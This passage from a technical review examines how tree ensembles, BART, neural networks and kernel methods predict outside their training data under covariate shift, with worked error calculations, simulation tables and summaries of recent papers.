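where $L_b(x)$ is the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1, so a forest cannot predict above the highest training outcome or below the lowest. Boosted trees and BART add their trees up, and a sum has no such limit. Suppose patients with neither of two risk factors have an outcome of 0, patients with only one of them have an outcome of 1, and the training data contain nobody with both. For a patient with both, a forest predicts at most 1. Boosted trees with one split each learn a separate step for each factor, and with enough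 trees they predict 2. The sum is the better prediction only if the two effects really do add.

### BART's prior and its intervals

BART should have an advantage outside the training data because it also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. In *BART*, Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008) give numerical values for the prior that keeps the trees shallow and their leaf values small. A node at depth $d$ splits with probability $0.95/(1+d)^2$, so the root splits 95 percent of the time, its children 24 percent and its grandchildren 11 percent. As a result, 83 percent of trees under the prior have two or three leaves.

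For the leaf values, Chipman and colleagues first rescale the outcomes so that the smallest is −0.5 and the largest 0.5, and then give each value a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\sigma_\mu = \frac{0.5}{k\sqrt m}.$$

With the defaults of $k = 2$ and $m = 200$ trees, the prior standard deviation of each leaf value is 0.018, or less than 2 percent of the observed range of outcomes. A prediction is the sum of 200 leaf values, so its prior standard deviation is $0.018 \times \sqrt{200} = 0.25$. The average outcome at any input then has a 95 percent prior probability of lying between the smallest and largest observed outcomes.

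The width of BART's prediction intervals hardly changes with distance from the training data. Far from the data, a Bayesian model ought to fall back on its prior, which for BART would mean a prediction in the middle of the outcome range and an interval about as wide as the whole range. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) explains why this does not happen. Standard BART software never draws a threshold beyond the training data, so there are no empty outer leaves for the prior to fill. Instead, the leaves at the edge, which do hold data, extend outwards. Each posterior draw is therefore constant beyond the edge, and the spread of the draws does not grow with distance. Most of the interval's width comes from the estimated noise.

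Wang and colleagues measured the consequences with XBART, a faster variant of BART that grows each tree from scratch instead of making small changes to an existing one. They drew 200 training cases with ten independent inputs of standard deviation 1, and 200 test cases whose inputs had standard deviation 1.5. About half of the test cases lay outside the training range in at least one input. The table gives the share of new outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90 percent of them, averaged over ten repetitions.

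| True function | Test cases inside the training range | Test cases outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all ten inputs | 84% | 58% |
| Ten times the distance from a fixed point, plus a small wave | 83% | 30% |
| $5\sin(3x_1) + 2x_2^2 + 3x_3x_4$ | 80% | 62% |
| Largest of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 85% | 77% |

The intervals were too narrow even inside the training range, so extrapolation does not explain all of the shortfall. But on the weighted sum, the typical error was 78 percent larger outside the range than inside, while the intervals were only 2 percent wider. Results were best on the largest-of-three function, probably because seven of its ten inputs have no effect, so a case can be far outside the range in those inputs without making the prediction worse. Results were worst on the distance function, which rises steeply in every direction.

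Two obvious remedies failed. The first refits the model without each training case in turn and sets the width of the intervals from the errors on the omitted cases. On the weighted sum, its intervals covered only 63 percent of points outside the training range, because the omitted cases come from within that range and their errors don't measure the error beyond it. The second was a larger training sample. When the sample grew from 50 to 500 cases, coverage of the points still outside its range fell, probably because intervals narrow as the sample grows, while a constant prediction stays just as far from a rising trend.

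### A line against a flat continuation

How well a constant predicts outside the training data depends on the true function. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the target inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$, with unlimited data and no noise, so neither model overfits. The linear model is the least-squares line through the training data. The tree ensemble has leaves so narrow that its prediction at $x = 1$ equals the true value there. That value is 1 in every case below, so the ensemble predicts 1 throughout the target range.

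For the truth $f(x) = x$, the line is exactly right and the flat continuation has mean squared error

$$\int_1^2 (x-1)^2\,dx = \tfrac13.$$

For $f(x) = x^2$, the training data give the line $x - \tfrac16$, and the two errors are

$$\int_1^2\big(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\big)^2dx \approx 1.34, \qquad \int_1^2\big(x^2-1\big)^2dx \approx 2.53.$$

| Truth | Fitted line | Error of the line | Error of the flat continuation |
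|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 0 | 0.33 |
| $x^2$ | $x - 1/6$ | 1.34 | 2.53 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | $x$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $1 - \lvert x - 1\rvert$ | $x$ | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The first, third and fourth truths are the same function on $[0, 1]$, so they produce identical training data, and no test on held-out source cases could tell them apart. Beyond the data, the trend continues in the first, stops at 1 in the third, and turns back down in the fourth. More generally, if the truth beyond the data is $1 + s(x-1)$, the line has error $(1-s)^2/3$ and the flat continuation has error $s^2/3$. The line has the lower error when the true slope beyond the data is more than half the slope within the data.

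The quadratic truth is different because its curvature is visible in the training data. The line still predicts badly, since its slope of 1 is an average over the training range and the true slope over the target range runs from 2 to 4. Adding $x^2$ as a feature would remove the error.

Subject knowledge may settle how to extrapolate when the data cannot. Friedberg and colleagues mention that people's labour-market outcomes improve with their parents' education but with diminishing returns, so the true curve lies somewhere between a straight line and a plateau. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) write in *Progression* that models of insurance losses and wildfire risk driven by climate variables often deliberately assume a constant above the largest training observation. A constant also limits the error. If the true value always stays between 0 and 1, a constant prediction in that range has a squared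 error of at most 1 at any distance from the training data, while the error of a rising line has no limit.

With finite data, a forest does slightly worse than the table suggests. Leaves near the edge of the training data cannot be centred on that edge, as *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) points out, so they average outcomes from one side only. If the true function is $x$ and the last leaf has width 0.1, the forest predicts 0.95 instead of 1 from 0.9 onwards, and its error on the target rises from 0.33 to 0.39.

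### Averaging where training data are thin

Inside the training range, the weakness of a single tree is instability. In a thinly sampled region, a leaf may hold a handful of cases, and a slightly different sample can move the thresholds and replace most of them. If each tree's prediction at some input has variance $v$ and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

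$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{B}.$$

With $v = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, averaging a hundred trees reduces the variance to 0.307. The remaining variance comes from the training sample, which all the trees share.

The number of trees a forest needs depends on the shift. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly proved a rule for this number in November 2026, and the five trees that suffice under the $x^3$ shift are one case of it. The rule applies to a uniform target on $[0, 1]$ and a source density proportional to $x^\alpha$, so source cases near 0 become scarcer as $\alpha$ grows. Their model's prediction at an input is the average outcome of all training cases that share a cell with that input in any of the model's $M$ random trees.

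The threshold for $M$ comes from a race between small probabilities. For a target input within a tiny distance $t$ of 0, one tree's cell ends within another $t$ with a probability roughly proportional to $t$, and all $M$ cells do so with a probability proportional to $t^M$. When that happens, the model has only the source cases in a stretch of length about $t$ next to 0, and their share of the source is proportional to $t^{\alpha+1}$. The variance is proportional to one over this share, and the share of target inputs so close to 0 is proportional to $t$. Multiplying these together, such cases contribute

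$$t \cdot t^{M} \cdot t^{-(\alpha+1)} = t^{\,M-\alpha}$$

to the quantity that governs the variance. It fades away for small $t$ only if $M$ is greater than $\alpha$. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that the quantity is infinite for $M \le \alpha$ and that the estimator reaches the best possible rate for $M \ge \alpha + 2$. For $\alpha = 10$ that means twelve trees.

Ordinary forests and BART use hundreds of trees, so the threshold would rarely matter in practice if it applies to them. It may not, because their trees use the outcomes to choose split points, which makes the trees more alike. The proofs also do not show that adding trees always helps, since a larger ensemble pools cases from farther away and the bound on the bias grows slowly with $M$. The theory requires every target input to lie within the range of the source data. Beyond that range, each tree's prediction is constant,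 so the ensemble's prediction is constant too.

### Tree methods modified to extrapolate

Local linear forests keep the forest's weights $\alpha_i(x)$ but replace the weighted average by a weighted regression. At each new input $x$, Friedberg and colleagues choose a level $\mu$ and a slope vector $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\big(Y_i - \mu - (X_i - x)\theta\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

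and $\mu$ is the prediction. The slope corrects for neighbours that lie mostly on one side, which is the trouble near an edge. Friedberg and colleagues also change the splitting rule. They first run a ridge regression in each group and then cut on what it leaves unexplained, so that the trees do not waste splits on a trend that the final regression can capture.

With the correction, predictions beyond the largest training input lie on a straight line because, as Buriticá and Engelke note, the weights no longer change there. With one input, the slope of that line is $c/(v+\lambda)$, where $c$ is the weighted covariance of input and outcome among the training cases at the edge, $v$ is the weighted variance of the input, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. A penalty of zero gives the full local slope, and a very large penalty makes the line nearly flat, like the predictions of an ordinary forest.

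In the quadratic example with unlimited data, an unpenalised local fit finds the slope of 2 at the edge and predicts $2x - 1$. Its error on the target is 0.2, compared with 1.34 for the ordinary line. For $\min(x, 1)$, its error is 0.33, the same as the line's.

Noise makes local slope estimates unreliable. Suppose there are 500 training cases on $[0, 1]$, the noise has variance 1, and the fit at the edge gives equal weight to the 50 or so cases above 0.9. The estimated slope then has a standard deviation of about 4.9, compared with about 0.15 for a line through all 500 cases. One unit beyond the data, a slope error of 4.9 would change the prediction by more than twice as much as a true slope of 2. The penalty on the slope is therefore essential. Friedberg and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which scores predictions inside the training range and so cannot show how large the slope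 should be beyond it.

A related approach fits a linear model in every leaf. *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (2025) builds a forest from such trees and includes a guard against extrapolation, which is sensible when each leaf has few cases for estimating a slope.

The progression method of Buriticá and Engelke allows predictions to follow a curve beyond the training data. Suppose the outcome rises with a single input and has no noise. An input that only one in 10,000 others exceed then has an outcome that only one in 10,000 others exceed. If an analyst can estimate how extreme inputs and extreme outcomes are distributed, the prediction for an extreme input is the outcome that is exceeded equally rarely, whatever the shape of the curve. Extreme value theory provides both estimates by fitting a standard tail formula to the largest observations of each, such as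 the top 100 of 1,000.

To allow for noise, Buriticá and Engelke's method, progression, converts input and outcome to a common scale on which both follow the same bell-like distribution with exponential tails. They show that, for many kinds of model, the median outcome on that scale is close to a straight line in the tail. They fit the line with forest weights and convert the result back. In their simulations with 1,000 cases, the ordinary forest's predictions were constant beyond the data and the local linear forest's followed a straight line. Progression's predictions curved with the true function, although they overshot when it was quadratic.

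Under their theorem, the relative error shrinks to zero, up to a certain distance beyond the data, as the fit moves further into the tail. This is a weaker guarantee than a small squared error, since an error of 1 percent on a predicted loss of a million is still 10,000. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) stresses that the distance depends on the sample size. The theorem also requires noise that is not much more extreme than the signal, and inputs and outcomes without an upper limit, which rules out the uniform inputs of the example above. Buriticá and Engelke verify the conditions only for relationships that keep growing or falling like a power of the input, which $\min(x, 1)$ does not. For several inputs, their version assumes that the effects add up.

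Wang and colleagues focus on prediction intervals that accurately reflect uncertainty. They keep the fitted BART model unchanged and attach a Gaussian process to each leaf. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby inputs have similar values. If a new case falls outside the central 95 percent of the leaf's training cases on an input that the tree has split on, the Gaussian process replaces the leaf's constant prediction. It uses up to 100 of the leaf's training cases, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them.

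Coverage outside the training range rose from 58 to 82 percent on the weighted sum, from 30 to 47 percent on the distance function, from 62 to 71 percent on the sine function and from 77 to 87 percent on the largest of three. It was still below 90 percent on all four, and far below on the distance function. The typical error also fell, by 29 percent on the weighted sum.

The influence of the training cases fades over a few leaf widths, after which each prediction returns to the leaf's constant. With the settings that Wang and colleagues use, each tree can add at most the variance of the training outcomes divided by the number of trees, so all the trees together add at most that variance. The intervals therefore stop widening at some distance from the training data, and a trend that continues will eventually fall outside them.

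Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, apply the same idea to a single tree whose splits use weighted sums of the inputs, with a probability distribution over the weights. Instead of a hard switch, they blend the leaf's average $\bar y$ with the Gaussian process prediction $\mu(x)$:

$$\hat f(x) = (1-w)\,\bar y + w\,\mu(x), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-\tau)/T}},$$

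where $d$ is the distance of $x$ from the centre of the leaf's training cases, measured in units of their spread, $\tau$ is the distance at which the two count equally, and $T$ sets how gradual the change is.

They tested the new model on the true function $2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1.3 and 2. The true values never exceed 6 in the training range and never fall below 7.8 in the test range, so a tree with constant leaves predicts far too low for every test case. The new model had a much smaller error, and its reported uncertainty grew as the test cases moved away from the training data. But the true function was linear, which suits a method that extends a local trend, and the only competitor was the same tree with constant leaves. Very far from the training data, under the usual similarity measures, the new model's prediction loses the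 trend and returns to a preset average.

Andonovikj and colleagues also ran ordinary cross-validation on 20 public datasets, without a deliberate shift. The new model had a lower error than its competitor on 14 of them, the same error on one and a higher error on five. They describe the five increases as minor, although on a dataset of diamond prices the error rose by about a sixth, from 4.98 to 5.82 percent of the highest price. For each fold they tried two similarity measures and kept the one with the lower error on the test cases, which favours the new model because they made no such choice for its competitor.

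## What do neural networks and kernel methods predict outside their training data?

Beyond its training data, a tree ensemble repeats the values of its outermost leaves. A neural network extends the outermost piece of its fitted function, which usually has a slope, so its predictions keep rising or falling. The predictions of kernel methods that use the Gaussian similarity $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$ gradually return to a preset value.

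### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

The function $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, goes by the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A network with one input and one layer of $m$ such units computes

$$\hat f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^m a_j \max(0,\; w_j x + b_j).$$

ReLU unit $j$ adds nothing on one side of its breakpoint, $-b_j/w_j$, and a straight line of slope $a_j w_j$ on the other. Between neighbouring breakpoints the same units are on, so the prediction is a straight line whose slope is the sum of $a_j w_j$ over those units. With several inputs, the straight segments become flat, tilted pieces. Extra layers make more pieces, but the number stays finite. Past the last breakpoint no unit switches on or off, so the outermost piece continues forever.

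Training data determine where the breakpoints go inside the training range, but not outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve units. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data had mostly moved the breakpoints to better places.

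### How soon the line begins

If a network has finitely many linear pieces, its predictions eventually follow a straight line in any direction, but the last bend could lie far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this usually matters little. Their theorem covers an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent in tiny steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the network's predictions approaches a constant, coming within $\epsilon$ of it at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. The constant depends on the direction and the training data.

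The proof uses the fact that such a network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with a particular similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel. For a network without the offsets $b_j$, it is

$$k(x,x') = c\;\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\big(x^\top x' + (w^\top x)(w^\top x')\big)\,\mathbf 1\{w^\top x\ge 0\}\,\mathbf 1\{w^\top x'\ge 0\}\Big],$$

where $w$ is a random vector with standard normal entries. Multiply $x$ by a positive number $t$. Both terms in the round brackets grow $t$-fold, and the sign of $w^\top x$ stays the same, so $k(tx,x') = t\,k(x,x')$. Since the prediction is a weighted sum of such similarities, $\hat f(tx) = t\hat f(x)$, which is a straight line along the ray. Offsets bend the line near the origin and matter less and less farther out.

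Xu and colleagues tested the result on ordinary finite networks, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded 100 predictions from the edge of the data out to ten times the training range and fitted a line to them. More than 96 percent of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. This is good evidence that predictions are nearly linear far from the training data, but weaker evidence about inputs close to it. A curve that stays level for the first tenth of the measured distance and then climbs steadily still has an $R^2$ of 0.997, and most real shifts probably fall within that first tenth.

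### When a network learns a linear truth

When the true function is linear, extrapolating in a straight line is accurate only if the slope is right in every direction. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that if the training inputs come from a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, then as the sample grows, the wide network converges to the true linear function everywhere, even far from the data.

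A network can fail to extrapolate a linear function when its training inputs cover too few directions. Suppose the input is one-dimensional, all training inputs are positive, the true function is $x$, and the network has no offsets. For a negative $x$ and a positive $x_i$, no $w$ makes both $w^\top x$ and $w^\top x_i$ positive, so their similarity is zero. The network therefore predicts 0 for all negative inputs, while a line fitted to the same data predicts them perfectly. In $d$ dimensions, linear regression without an intercept needs $d$ linearly independent inputs to determine its coefficients. The corresponding exact result for the network uses $2d$ inputs, $d$ perpendicular ones and their opposites.

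When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks on linear functions, errors far outside the data were small if the training inputs covered all directions from the origin, and much larger if one input was fixed or some inputs were always positive. Centring inputs and outcomes on their training means, a routine step, puts the origin in the middle of the data, so the inputs usually cover all directions. Centring does not help if two inputs always move together in the source data, because some directions are still missing. Linear regression cannot separate the effects of the two inputs in that case either.

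### Smooth activations

A unit's activation is the function it applies, and many networks use a smooth activation instead of ReLU. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$ with three networks of 64 units and examined their predictions out to $\pm 6$ and beyond. Outside the fitted range, the ReLU network should continue with roughly the curve's slope at the edge. For $x > 3$, this gives about $6x - 9$, which is 27 at $x=6$, where the true value is 36.

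The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides. As the input moves away from the data, the sigmoid units level off one after another, and so does the whole prediction. It levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other, not at 9, the true value at the edge of the data, because some units were still changing at the edge.

GELU, the usual choice in the transformer networks behind language models, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. A single GELU unit is nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other. A GELU network fitted to a U-shaped curve generally rises on both sides, because the fit takes units that face each way. In the trained network, 34 units faced right and 30 faced left, and the outer slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Between −6 and 6, this network followed the parabola more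 closely than the other two, but at $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths and random starts, 14 rose on both sides. The exception fit poorly, and all its units faced right.

A neural network can extrapolate well when its activation function resembles the true function. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic functions correctly. Four-layer networks with the same activation did not, because squaring three times can produce polynomials of degree eight.

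Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal form matches the process that generated the data, and that neither more data nor larger networks can make up for a mismatch. For example, a ReLU network can represent $|x|$ exactly and continue it correctly once the training range includes the corner. It can also learn a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but not from training data that cover only three of them.

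This is a persuasive account of exact prediction at any distance, but that standard is too strict for covariate shift. A target population usually lies at a limited distance from the training data, and a user wants a small average error there, not zero error everywhere. The GELU network's approximation of the parabola could be good enough for a mild shift. The standard also gives linear regression no general advantage, since linear regression meets it only when the true function is linear in its features.

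Some networks' predictions level off instead of continuing a trend. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found on eight datasets that predictions moved towards the single value that best fits the training data as inputs became more unusual. These networks had many inputs, and often had normalisation layers, which keep internal values bounded, or outputs confined to probabilities. The straight-line result applies best to plain regression networks with few inputs.

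### Why equally accurate networks disagree

If a ReLU network is exactly right on $[0,2]$, adding the unit $3\max(0,x-1)$ leaves its predictions on $[0,1]$ unchanged but gives it a mean squared error of 3 on $[1,2]$. No amount of source data from $[0,1]$ can therefore distinguish the original network from the modified one.

A ReLU network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict constant values outside their range, as a tree does. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, prove that such a network exists for any training set with one input variable and distinct input values. Between neighbouring points, its predictions follow a straight line. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this network.

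The network that training produces depends partly on chance. A unit that is off at every training input doesn't affect the training error, so gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage by a weight penalty. If the unit's breakpoint lies just beyond the training data, it switches on for target inputs past that point and adds an arbitrary slope to the prediction. If the weights and offsets start out uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the training inputs lie in $[0,1]$, then on average one unit in sixteen starts out off throughout the training range and switches on somewhere between 1 and 2.

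Target error also depends on when training stops, because gradient descent is slow to fit the coefficients of inputs that vary little in the source. For example, suppose a linear model has two uncorrelated inputs with source variances of 1 and 0.01, both true coefficients are 1, and both estimates start at 0. If each step halves the gap between the first estimate and its true value, it closes only 0.5 percent of the gap for the second. After 20 steps the first estimate is almost exactly 1 and the second is about 0.1, which adds only 0.008 to the source error. If the second input has variance 1 in the target, the same mistake adds 0.82 to the target error. After 1,000 steps both errors are negligible. Wide networks learn different patterns at different speeds for the same reason, so two runs with nearly equal source error can have very different target errors.

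*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) illustrates the result with a cubic function and training inputs between −2 and 2. A network with 100 hidden units fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its predictions outside that range were arbitrary. Xu and colleagues show two networks trained on $|x|$ with different settings, only one of which continued the V correctly. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to produce such disagreement on purpose, by training sets of models that perform alike on the source data and differently elsewhere. It concludes that validation on source data is not a reliable way to choose between them.

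Limiting a network's slope reduces its possible error outside the training region. Hong and Kratsios show that if the true function never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance, a network with the same limit can keep its error to about $L$ times the distance from the training region. However, an analyst has to supply $L$, and the true function may be steeper in the target than anywhere seen in the source.

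Shen and Meinshausen mention training several networks from different starting weights or subsamples and using the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. A wide spread is a useful warning, but a narrow one is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because networks with the same activation function tend to extrapolate in similar ways. In a test by Rocha and colleagues on a wave with changing frequency, ensembles of deep networks made wrong predictions with high confidence far from the training data.

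*Engression* proposes a way to learn about a function $g$ beyond the training data. It assumes that noise is added to the input before $g$ is applied, so that $Y = g(X+\eta)$ instead of $g(X)+\eta$. If training inputs stop at 1 and $\eta$ is sometimes 0.5, some outcomes near the edge equal $g(1.5)$. A network that learns the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, can then recover part of $g$ beyond 1, provided $g$ always rises or always falls. Larger noise extends the range that can be recovered. When the noise is added after $g$ is applied, outcomes near the edge carry no information about $g$ beyond 1.

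### Kernel methods and the return to a default

With the Gaussian similarity, every term in kernel ridge regression's weighted sum shrinks to 0 as $x$ moves away from the training data, so the prediction approaches 0, or the training mean if the analyst subtracted it before fitting. A larger $\gamma$ makes the similarity fall faster. With $\gamma = 50$, an input 0.5 beyond the edge of the training data has a similarity below 0.000004 to every training case. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its similarity to the nearest case is still 0.88, so the data still affect the prediction well past the edge.

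A Gaussian process with this similarity makes the same kind of prediction and adds a measure of uncertainty. Far from the data, its mean and standard deviation return to those of the prior, so its intervals widen where BART's stay narrow. These intervals are only as reliable as the prior. For example, suppose the true average outcome is $x$, the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the prior has the mean and standard deviation of the training outcomes, 0.5 and 0.29. The 95 percent band for the average outcome then settles at about −0.07 to 1.07, and the true value is outside it soon after the data end.

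Kernel predictions return to a default far from the training data when the similarity is Gaussian, but other kernels can behave differently. The neural tangent kernel grows with distance, and its predictions are linear along rays from the origin. The similarity $x^\top x'$ gives ridge regression, whose predictions are linear everywhere.

The table adds two models to the example from the previous section, which has training inputs on $[0,1]$, target inputs on $[1,2]$, unlimited data and no noise. The first is an ideal network that keeps the slope it has at the edge of the training interval. The second is a Gaussian kernel so narrow that its prediction drops to the training mean immediately outside that interval.

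| Truth | Fitted line | Flat continuation | Network keeping its edge slope | Narrow Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.08 |
| $x^2$ | 1.34 | 2.53 | 0.20 | 4.76 |
| $\min(x,1)$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| $1-\lvert x-1\rvert$ | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.08 |

The ideal network makes the same predictions here as the unpenalised local linear fit. The kernel does best on the last true function by luck, because that function averages 0.5 on the target distribution, the same as in training.

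A trained network may not keep the slope it has at the edge of its training data. If its prediction is correct at $x=1$ and then continues with slope $\hat s$ where the true slope is $s$, its error is $(\hat s - s)^2/3$. If the true function is $x$, a slope of 2.5 gives an error of 0.75, compared with 1/3 for a flat continuation.

### When the source covers the target

The theory is more favourable to networks if every target input can also occur in the source. If the density ratio never exceeds $B$, a model's excess error on the target is at most $B$ times its excess error on the source. In the V-shaped example, $B$ is 5. The bound helps little with a misspecified line, because the line's source error eventually stops falling. A network that grows with the sample can bring its source error towards zero, and its target error must then approach zero too.

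*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) extends this to density ratios with no upper limit. The argument splits the source inputs at a ratio of about $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of source cases. Below the split, the shift multiplies the error by at most about $\log N$. Above it, inputs are so rare that they add only about $1/N$ to the error, if predictions are bounded and the probability of a ratio above $u$ falls exponentially in $u$. The error of an unweighted network then falls with $N$ at the same rate on the target as on the source, up to logarithmic factors.

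The tail condition holds, for example, when the source is exponential with mean 1 and the target-to-source density ratio is $x$. It fails for two normal distributions with equal spread and different means, but a weaker result applies there, with a penalty that grows more slowly than any power of $N$. Neither result covers a shift from an exponential source to an exponential target with twice the mean, because the best possible rate from source data alone is slower in that case, as Zamolodtchikov's theory shows.

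The theorem for networks includes a factor of at least the eighth power of $\log N$, which is about 17 million for 3,000 cases, so it describes how error falls as $N$ grows but not how large the error is. It also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training error in its class, which gradient descent may not do. The simulations are more informative about the size of the error. They used five gamma-distributed inputs and two nonlinear outcomes, and the table shows mean squared errors averaged over 100 repetitions.

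| Noise (standard deviation) | Source cases | Unweighted, on source | Unweighted, on target | Weighted by true ratio, on target | Weighted by estimated ratio, on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.201 | 0.623 | 0.819 | 2.080 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.332 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 0.959 | 2.000 | 2.435 | 3.691 |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.210 | 0.480 | 0.851 | 1.344 |

In all 18 settings, the unweighted network had lower target error than both weighted networks, including the one given the true density ratio. Its target error was always two to four times its source error. The comparison included no linear model or forest, so we can't tell whether the network was the best choice.

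Xu, Yu and Huang caution that unweighted training is not always close to the best. Earlier work constructed populations in which unweighted kernel regression with a constraint on the fit converges more slowly on the target than on the source. In *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026) prove that weighted and unweighted networks both reach the best rate when the ratio is bounded, including for many kinds of time series. When the ratio is unbounded but all its moments are finite, they prove this only for the weighted network, which leaves open whether the unweighted one fails.

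Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, use unlabelled target inputs without estimating a ratio. They fit the sum of two functions, $f+b$, to the source outcomes, penalise the size of $b$ at the target inputs, and then discard $b$ and predict with $f$. The helper $b$ can absorb errors where target cases are rare, which leaves $f$ to be accurate where they are common. With unlimited data, the procedure minimises

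$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{p(X)}{p(X)+\lambda q(X)}\,\big(f(X)-f^*(X)\big)^2\right],$$

where $f^*$ is the true average outcome and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. In the V-shaped example, errors on the right half count at 1/6 of their full weight when $\lambda = 1$ and at 2/3 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Lowering $\lambda$ brings the criterion closer to the true target error, but part of the error bound grows like $1/\lambda$. Where the source has no cases, $p(X)$ is zero and so is the weight. For the move from $[0,1]$ to $[1,2]$, the criterion is therefore zero for every $f$, and the guarantee is empty.

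Networks have their clearest theoretical advantage over local averages when many inputs combine in simple steps. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies true functions built from smooth steps that each use only $K$ quantities. For a weighted network trained on several sources, the error falls like $n_{\text{eff}}^{-2p/(2p+K)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size and $p$ measures smoothness. The exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs. With $p=1$ and $K=2$, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data, while a general function of 20 inputs with the same smoothness would need $10^{11}$ times as much.

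The effective sample size in that rate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{(1+\sigma_{\rho,j})\,\sigma_{\epsilon,j}^2},$$

where source $j$ has $n_j$ cases, noise variance $\sigma_{\epsilon,j}^2$ and a shift of size $\sigma_{\rho,j}$, which bounds how widely its density ratio varies. With a noise variance of 1, 10,000 cases from a source with $\sigma_{\rho,j} = 4$ count as 2,000 cases from the target population itself.

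## Is overfitting the cause, and does regularisation help?

A flexible model can do badly on the target population because it has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the noise in its training sample. It can also fit the source well but extrapolate wrongly to inputs that the source rarely or never produces. More source data of the same kind reduce the first error but not the second. Overfitting is the usual explanation, and Andrews and colleagues tested it on their lottery data, but calculations in simple cases already show how much regularisation can reduce each error.

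### Fewer bins

In the V-shaped example with 500 training cases, the model with ten bins had a target error of 0.053, against 0.046 for the straight line. Ten bins were too many. With $K$ equal bins, the squared bias is $1/(12K^2)$. Half the bins have a target-to-source ratio of 1/5 and half a ratio of 5, which average 2.6, so

$$\text{target error} \approx \frac{1}{12K^2} + \frac{2.6\,K}{n}, \qquad \text{source error} \approx \frac{1}{12K^2} + \frac{K}{n}.$$

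These formulas hold for even $K$, which puts the corner of the V on a boundary between bins. At $n = 500$ they give:

| Bins | Squared bias | Variance on source | Variance on target | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0040 | 0.0104 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0080 | 0.0208 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.0023 | 0.0120 | 0.0312 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0200 | 0.0520 | 0.021 | 0.053 |

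Using four bins instead of ten halves the target error and beats the line comfortably. The line has a lower error than four bins only with fewer than about 190 training cases, whereas it beat ten bins up to about 600. If the true function were $f(x) = -x$, however, four bins would still have an error of 0.026, compared with 0.008 for the line. Tuning the number of bins removes the avoidable variance, but the binned model still has to use local averages to learn the linear relationship that the line assumes.

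Setting the derivative of each error with respect to $K$ to zero gives the best number of bins:

$$K_{\text{source}} = \Big(\frac{n}{6}\Big)^{1/3}, \qquad K_{\text{target}} = \Big(\frac{n}{6 \times 2.6}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The optimal number of bins is smaller for the target than for the source by a factor of $2.6^{1/3} \approx 1.4$. At $n = 500$ the optimum is 4.4 for the source and 3.2 for the target, and the best even number is four for both. At $n = 100{,}000$ the optima are about 26 and 19.

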